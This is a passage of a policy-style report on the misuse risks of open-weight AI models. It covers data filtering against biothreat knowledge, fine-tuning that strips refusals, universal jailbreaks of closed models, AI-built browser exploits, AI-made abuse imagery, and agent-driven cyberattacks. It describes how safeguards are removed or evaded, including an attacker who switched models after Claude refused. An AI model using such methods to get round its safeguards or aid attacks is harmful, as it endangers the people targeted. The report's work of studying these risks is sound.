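*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on ordinary text, and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the last stage. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents to the last stage. Filtering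 took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then tested the models on public questions about fairly harmless subjects close to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these multiple-choice questions right, so the team also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

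The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected by later training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other protections.

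Ten thousand steps of retraining is a small obstacle in itself. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $240 at the rental rate of $6.98 per chip per hour used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding suitable text would be harder. The dataset and tests they used cost their creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

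A user can also supply the missing information without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding a second defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which a novice wouldn't know what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, but say they know of no test of whether this is also true of large models. If it is, a filtered model with a search engine would be much less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered model.

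#### Larger models and imperfect filters

Evidence from larger models is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on its biology scores compared with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. But half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing nearly all the biology data.

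Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

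They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. Larger models also needed less retraining to recover the missing knowledge, relative to their original training compute.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to handle the examples that filters miss. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, confined what it learned about biology to a small part of the model, and then deleted that part. In a related experiment with two languages, what the model learned from material the filter had missed mostly ended up in the part to be deleted, so the deletion removed much of that knowledge too.

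The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject. That is the same as after strict filtering, and seven times as many as after a standard method for making a trained model forget. The technique's protection therefore lasts no longer than filtering's, though it copes better with labelling mistakes. It also slowed general learning by 6%. Together, the three studies make it fairly clear that small models are slower to learn something they never knew than to relearn something that later training only suppressed.

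#### Hacking is harder to filter out

Much of the skill in hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can work out why a program crashes already has much of the ability needed to turn the crash into an attack. A developer could leave security papers and published exploits out of the training data, but leaving out code would ruin the model's ability to program.

Casper and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. That is encouraging for virology, but hacking doesn't clearly belong to either group.

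Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still beat its predecessor at hacking. This is some evidence of how well leaving material out works in a very large model. The result is for the model as Moonshot trained it, before anyone had tried to add the material back through further training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a model's knowledge of virology and cybersecurity in separate modules that a developer could switch on or off. The cybersecurity module learns from academic papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, while the shared part of the model learns from most of the code. Leaving out the module might remove the knowledge from those papers, but the model would still be able to write code.

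Attackers would also find it easier to get training data for hacking than for biology. Hacking competitions publish their challenges, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, so a model can improve by trial and error without an expert writing the answers. GLM-5.3's large gain in building exploits came from post-training alone, though someone with far less computing power than Z.ai might not achieve as large a gain.

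### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and train it so that later modifications don't easily bring out harmful behaviour. Papers proposing such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

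*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had purpose-built defences. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%, to exclude those that broke the model. For every model, at least one of these attacks produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

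These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests measured how readily they complied with harmful requests more than how dangerous they were. But the purpose-built defences failed too, and Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. At best, such a defence could make removing the safeguards expensive.

It would help even less against hacking, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already attempt exploits when asked. A developer would first have to decide which security work the model should refuse. Closed providers can make exceptions for verified professionals, but a refusal that nobody could remove from published weights would also apply to defenders.

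### Testing the worst case before release

Because safeguards may not last, a developer can test what a model could do without them before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the resources to build such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking.

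On most tests, these versions scored below o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High" risk. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field. The test results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the models.

This kind of test works for hacking as well as biology, but its result may not stay valid for long. The extra hacking training raised scores by less than the margin of error, because most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. Developers are fixing these weaknesses to make agents better at ordinary work, so later models may become better hackers without any training in hacking. People can also write better software for running a published model as an agent, and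 the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test shows it is more dangerous.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open models already available and found that it would add little in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that a developer relying on this comparison alone could justify a long series of small steps towards a dangerous model, and they recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

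Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published results from adversarial retraining before release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 wasn't such a test, because it left the model's trained refusals in place.

### Jailbreaks and stolen weights

Closed models' safeguards fail too. Testers at the nonprofit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, according to The Next Web. They found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. Some companies also let customers train closed models on their own data, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers weakened safeguards this way. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would escape the server's protections altogether.

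Jailbreaks narrow the difference between open and closed models most for short requests. If someone needs a single dangerous answer, one successful jailbreak is enough, and a later ban comes too late. In a long hacking operation on a monitored service, every message gives the provider another chance to notice and step in. CAISI, for example, allowed up to 300 messages for each exploit-building task.

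Hosting also makes filtered training data more effective. Rathi and Radford argue that a model lacking dangerous knowledge would have to reason at length about a harmful task, which would give classifiers more to detect. Someone who downloaded the model could let it reason as long as it needed without monitoring.

A stolen model might stay with one group, while published weights are available to everyone at once. But a group able to break into a leading AI company is probably a government or a very skilled criminal organisation, and could do more damage with the model than most people who download one. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to doubt that closed weights will keep dangerous abilities from the most capable attackers. They could still keep those abilities from the far more numerous less capable attackers, unless the thief publishes the weights.

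## Tests of how much open models help an attacker

The clearest evidence that a downloadable model helps attackers comes from hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In biology, the main laboratory trial found that AI models gave novices no significant benefit, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

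### How to measure marginal risk

Showing that a model can do something harmful isn't enough to show that publishing it is dangerous, because attackers may already have another way to do the same thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Applied to a criminal gang that wants to steal files through office workers' browsers, they would look like this:

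1. Specify the threat, meaning who attacks whom and how.
2. Estimate what the gang could do without open models, for example by hiring a specialist or getting past a closed model's filters.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as automatic browser updates.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds, ideally by giving similar people the same task with and without it.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
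6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to complete this exercise for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. People who disagreed about the risks had often studied different steps and made different assumptions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

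The result of such a test depends heavily on what alternative the attacker is assumed to have. GLM-5.3 adds little for an organisation that Anthropic has approved to use its Mythos models, but it could add a great deal for someone Anthropic would turn away.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the weights. Fasano and colleagues used ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3. Anthropic says Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built the benchmark. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit, code that turns a flaw into a working attack, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

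Those success rates are 12% and 14%, and chance could easily account for the difference. If the attempts were spread evenly over the benchmark's 41 flaws, each model tried each flaw ten times. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could then have come from as few as five flaws, so the totals are a poor guide to how many different flaws either model can exploit.

On a harder internal test, where the model had to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 6% of tasks and that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none.

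GLM-5.3 matched a closed model from April, but newer closed models were still ahead. In Z.ai's own timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

Anthropic also recorded how much human attention some attacks needed. In one experiment, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In another, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built an exploit that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. This took the model about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. Anthropic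 reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

These experiments are only partial evidence of marginal risk. A security researcher put in the 20 minutes, and a novice might not have known what to give the model or noticed when it went wrong. Each experiment is also a single success, so it can't show how often such an attempt would fail. Without a comparison group, the figures show what an attack required with the model but not how much the model saved.

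Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings because it competes with Z.ai, keeps its own weights private and was considering a stock market listing. It also used the study to argue for independent government testing of capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. But its view of GLM-5.3's ability is well supported. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion 12 days earlier, and Z.ai had reported a large jump in hacking ability.

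Anthropic and Z.ai differ more over safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", because simple methods got past its refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The next day the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, pointed out that Z.ai had built three layers of protection. But only the trained refusals carry over to a downloaded copy, so the other two layers don't resolve Anthropic's objection.

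Z.ai's stronger argument, made at the launch, is that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control access to them.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Software makers often publish a security fix before most users can install it. Firefox's developers, for example, correct flaws in the browser's public source code, but users get the corrections in a later release. Until then, anyone can read a correction and try to work out what it fixes. Anthropic says this work used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering, which means working out how software behaves from its finished code.

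Epoch AI's *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's public security fixes to build attacks on the browser. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox to attack and access to the public code changes made since its release. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the model picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and built the attack by itself. A user only had to open a web page for the attack to read a file from their computer. The model built working attacks for all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each.

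The speed matters because it removes the protection that software makers used to get from attacks being slow to build. If a fix is public for d days before users can install it, and an attack takes a days to build, even users who update as soon as they can are exposed for d − a days. If the fix takes a week to arrive, an attack that takes three weeks to build comes too late to affect these users, but one that takes two days leaves them exposed for five.

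The model needed more than the published fixes to complete the attack. Firefox displays web pages in an isolated process, and escaping from it required a flaw that nobody had disclosed. The model found and exploited one every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. If all six attacks relied on the same flaw, they are weaker evidence about later versions of Firefox than six attacks using different flaws would be. But the model's ability to find it is still worrying, because delivering fixes faster doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has reported.

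Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to build a similar attack on Chrome, a hundred times the cost of each Firefox attack, and failed. A single price for "an AI cyberattack" would therefore be misleading, because the cost can differ greatly even between two products that do the same job. Epoch AI warned that stronger models might still succeed against Chrome.

#### Comparison with closed models

Anthropic had run a related test with closed models in June 2026. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. The Windows source code isn't public, so keeping code private is only a partial defence. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models, they could build exploits too, though fewer.

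A model that fails on more than half of individual fixes could still succeed against nearly every release, because an attacker can choose the easiest fix. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of fixes. If the fixes were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding on at least one of five.

The marginal risk here comes mainly from access. Closed models could already do this work, but their providers restrict the strongest ones and filter public requests to the others. Someone running GLM-5.3 privately avoids both controls at little extra cost. The model can run on a server with eight data-centre chips, which costs about $56 an hour at the rental rate used earlier. If the server works about as fast as Epoch AI's set-up did, 12 to 48 hours would cost roughly $670 to $2,700.

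Epoch AI recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. It also advises against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

### What defenders gain from the same ability

Defenders can use these models to find flaws first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 22 security flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla argues that this ability favours defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert can, the attacker loses most of that advantage.

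Z.ai's audit with Chinese security teams gives some idea of how GLM models can help defenders. Of the 2,436 flaws it reported in open-source projects, 1,097 were of medium or high severity. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* notes that only 53 were public when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, because the company was keeping the rest secret while it told the affected projects. By mid-September, according to Z.ai, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products or work.

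These counts measure how many flaws were found, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Epoch AI's result makes any delay more of a problem, because attackers can study every fix published in open code. A browser with a full-time security team and automatic updates can benefit greatly from finding hundreds of flaws at once, but a small project with one volunteer could be worse off if it publishes fixes that its users are slow to install.

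Mozilla's results also came from closed models, so large defenders don't necessarily need open weights. The added benefit and the added risk of open weights both come mostly from giving access to people whom vetted programmes leave out.

Some people doubt that hacking ability at Mythos Preview's level is as dangerous as Anthropic suggests. Epoch AI mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about models that people can run unmonitored, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and can filter requests and ban users.

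### A laboratory trial with novices

Unlike the hacking studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is a randomised trial with a comparison group. In the summer of 2025, the trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of these people, 77 could use AI models and 76 had only the internet. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

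Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, but even that was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

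Novices gained much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. That makes them about 3.4 times as accurate; the paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 to 0.53), a difference that could be due to chance.

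Together, the studies suggest that AI helps novices more with knowledge and planning than with handling cells and equipment. This comparison is tentative because the studies used different people and tasks. But the difference is what one would expect, since a person can follow correct laboratory instructions and still contaminate a sample.

#### What the trial says about newer models

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they reached the level of mid-2025 closed models between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done with a downloaded model around that time, but a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out more than a year after the trial. A newer model might diagnose failed experiments better, and people have had more practice at using AI, but a novice would still need materials and manual skill.

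Newer tests of open-weight models show what a model will tell someone, but not whether that person could then do the laboratory work. OpenAI tested how well a specially trained version of gpt-oss answered biology questions, and CAISI tested which questions GLM-5.2 would answer. Repeating the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model, with its refusals removed, would be far more informative than another set of questions.

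The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain more from the same model, because they already have the practical skills the participants lacked. Since a successful biological attack could kill very many people, a small increase in its probability would matter much more than the same increase for a burglary of office files.

### Persuasion and fraud

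*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a large experiment on political opinions in which extra training made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a closed model. GPT-4o is now old, so the result doesn't show that open models match the most persuasive closed models of 2026, but it suggests that someone with the weights could make up for a small model's weaknesses by training it specifically to persuade.

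Fraud is harder to judge from such tests, because besides writing a convincing message, the fraudster has to reach victims and collect the money without a bank stopping the payment. Spam filters and bank checks work whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote the message. An open model could still make fraud cheaper by holding thousands of conversations at once, and no model provider would be able to spot the pattern across them.

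### Where the obstacles are

A freely runnable model helps an attacker most if the obstacle was a lack of knowledge or the need for skilled work at a computer, and least if it was something physical.

| Threat | Most relevant test result | What an attacker still needs | Likely added help from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 attacked six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each | A way to reach victims, and a target weaker than Chrome | Large for people without access to unfiltered closed models |
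| Biology | No significant gain in the laboratory; accuracy more than tripled on computer tasks | Practical skill, equipment and materials | Probably modest for novices; uncertain for trained biologists and newer models |
| Persuasion | A specially trained small model matched GPT-4o | An audience | Small for a single message; larger for long campaigns that a provider would notice |
| Fraud | No comparable measure of completed fraud | Victims and a way to collect money | Mainly cheaper labour |

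Hacking stands out partly because the model can check its own work. It can test an exploit by running it, so it can make hundreds of attempts overnight and keep what succeeds. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, and still not know why. Hacking also requires no controlled materials, so the attacker doesn't depend on a supplier who might refuse an order.

Most home computers can't run GLM-5.3, but an attacker can rent a server for two days or use the smaller Flash model. The blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3-Flash continuously, and that people will probably be able to use it to find and exploit flaws in real internet services with hardly any human involvement.

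The tests support part of that prediction. Flash built a working exploit for $20.40, but a researcher had chosen the flaws, and the experiment ran in an isolated environment. Someone attacking live services would also have to find suitable targets and avoid detection.

Attackers who already have some ability probably gain the most. An intelligence agency employs its own exploit writers, and a complete beginner may not know what to do with a working exploit. But a criminal group that can find victims and turn stolen access into money, and cannot write its own exploits, can now get them for about the price of a laptop if its targets are no harder to exploit than Firefox was in October.

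## The record of misuse outside any provider's view

Hackers have used open-weight models in real intrusions, and sex offenders have used them to make illegal images. But the public record can't show whether people misuse these models more than closed ones. Providers catch misuse of hosted models and publish what they find. When someone misuses a local model, other people see only the effects, such as a stolen database or an image on a forum.

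OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and October 2025, according to WSFL-TV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. No company could make such a count for copies of GLM-5.3 on private machines. The security company Check Point found that every AI-assisted attack it had analysed came to light through the attacker's mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, and never through the victim's defences, according to Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales con el uso de IA*. No provider monitors a model run locally, so of these two, only the attacker's mistakes could reveal the attack.

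Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 400 with local ones. If investigators identify the model in half of the hosted cases and 5% of the local ones, the record will show 50 hosted attacks and 20 local ones. These numbers are invented. Correcting the actual record would require the real detection rates, which nobody knows.

### Sexual images of children and adults

Open image models have the longest record of misuse. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source models remain "the tool of choice" for people who make sexual images of children with AI. The foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, has monitored AI since early 2023. Offenders retrain open models on pictures of particular children, including known victims of abuse, and share the results. One dark web forum offered 202 specialised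 models in December 2025.

The foundation's analysts have seen offenders warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep their requests and identify them. Some forums ban users who try to make these images with hosted models. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters some offenders and that local models let them avoid it. But members of these forums value anonymity highly, and less careful people may behave differently.

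| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | No figure yet |

The 2024 figure for still images is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the 2025 total. The 2026 figure, from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), is 40% higher than the total for all of 2025, but still images had fallen by about a third between 2024 and 2025. AI accounted for about 1% of all the abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

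The totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. The foundation believes it sees only part of the material, because offenders also keep models on offline devices and share them through encrypted networks.

None of these totals counts images made with local models separately, so the share that investigators can trace to them is unknown. An image file sometimes contains details of the model and software that made it, but offenders can often remove them. The foundation bases its view that offenders prefer open models on what its analysts see in forums. The jump in videos also fits that view, since several open video models came out in 2025, but the foundation says only that these models "may" have contributed.

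Police figures don't show what role local models play. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) quotes an official of Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the agency and the police are making arrests. But a count of arrests would show this role only if officers recorded which model each suspect had used.

Figures on adults are patchier. In South Korea in 2024, people shared thousands of sexual deepfakes through Telegram networks that reached the military and more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. These figures don't show which tools the offenders used.

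"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a sexual image, don't fit neatly into the division between hosted and local models. An app's operator can run an open-weight model on its own server without filters. The operator then sees users' requests, as other providers do, but its business is built on this misuse.

Large companies' hosted models have caused similar harm. In early 2026, X limited image editing by its chatbot Grok after users had told it to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). X acted after a public outcry, so hosting alone had not prevented the harm, but it did let X change the tool for all its users at once.

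### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools for testing network defences with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). The NCSC grouped open models and resold access together, so it's unclear from its statement how much of the rise depended on open weights. Criminals also steal access to AI services. One operation took nearly 3,000 access keys and account credentials in seven weeks, according to InfoCom's *Νέα έκθεση της Check Point Research για τον τριπλό ρόλο του AI* (2026).

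The attackers' tools searched for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used no new kinds of flaw. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That is useful advice for any single organisation, but it is less reassuring for a whole country, because many organisations have neglected the basics for years and attackers can now find the weaknesses in minutes.

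Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the figures don't link them to open-weight models.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government bodies and police since at least October. According to LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used a tool called ARTEX to break into several US government systems. The agencies have not confirmed China's involvement.

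ARTEX is free software for testing a network's defences, released in July 2026. It has no AI model of its own, so each user connects it to an open or closed one. In a notice on 13 November, the FBI gave more detail about the models attackers had connected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators had analysed, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. This is the strongest official link between the autumn attacks and open-weight models.

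Investigators have identified the models used in some ARTEX campaigns but not in others. Two of the fuller accounts are TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

| Target | Known effect | Models identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal data | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; also Claude Code and Grok | TechRadar; Infosecurity Magazine |
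| More than 200 organisations, from 17 October | Attackers active inside nine of them | Mainly DeepSeek; also a commercial model that investigators couldn't identify | iTnews |
| ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software | Access to more than 2,250 customer accounts | None | Infosecurity Magazine |
| CIA, FBI and Department of Agriculture systems | Full extent unknown | None; officials only suspect ARTEX | LB.ua |

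Accounts of even the identified cases can differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) mentions only Claude in connection with the South Korean attacks, so someone compiling a list from that article would count them as misuse of a closed model.

#### Open-weight does not mean local

An attacker who uses DeepSeek may still run it on a provider's server. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a campaign from May 2026 by a hacker in Zhuhai, China. The hacker had set up DeepSeek as an agent that searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded attack code and tried it without further instructions. The agent ran through DeepSeek's hosted service, so DeepSeek could have seen every request.

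All of the agent's attacks failed, but the hacker stole data from three organisations by more conventional means. Researchers found the operation because the agent accidentally made the hacker's whole working directory public. The hacker had also tried American models. OpenAI confirmed that, before Unit 42 contacted it, its safeguards had refused requests and it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

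This case shows the effect of a permissive provider rather than the absence of one, because DeepSeek could have offered the same service without publishing its weights. Since the weights are public, attackers could move to another host or their own server if DeepSeek tightened its rules. Check Point lists self-hosted open models among the ways attackers get AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). But none of the ARTEX reports above establishes that the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own hardware.

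Check Point has also studied ARTEX users' own records. It found 1,608 publicly accessible copies of the software, ten of which had exposed their full databases by mistake. DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often in these ten, and three had American models set up, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). One user switched to Chinese models after triggering the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, so the safeguards inconvenienced the attacker but didn't end the attack.

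In one of these campaigns, agents stole more than 300 certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps, though only three were fully usable. Check Point estimated that the AI cost $700 to $1,500. In another, agents exchanged 400,791 messages while trying to steal cryptocurrency and earned nothing, sometimes because they mistook a "success" message for a completed theft. Ten databases are a small sample, and they belong to users careless enough to leave them open. More skilled attackers may choose different models and waste less effort.

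#### Why attackers chose a cheaper model

The attackers in these cases mostly didn't use the best open-weight models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. State-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, though TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model they used.

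For attacks like these, the price of a good-enough model matters more than how many months the best open model trails the frontier. That lag matters more for attacks that need new flaws, such as the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built in Epoch AI's tests.

Attackers' preferences may also have shifted during 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) still called commercial models "the productive choice" even for people with openly malicious aims. By November, Chinese models dominated the ARTEX databases Check Point examined. The findings come from different groups of attackers, so they are only suggestive evidence of a change.

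#### A steady share of a growing total

The security firm VulnCheck found that the share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for 2025. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from under 700 to about 1,400.

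VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in recorded software flaws to AI, which defenders also use to find flaws. The share of flaws exploited, 1.4%, doesn't show which models attackers used. It also misses much of what the NCSC described, because weak passwords aren't recorded as software flaws. A country could therefore have a wave of successful break-ins without any change in that share.

Several outages in autumn 2026 that people blamed on AI attacks seem to have come from companies and agencies rushing out security updates, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*.

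### Text models without filters

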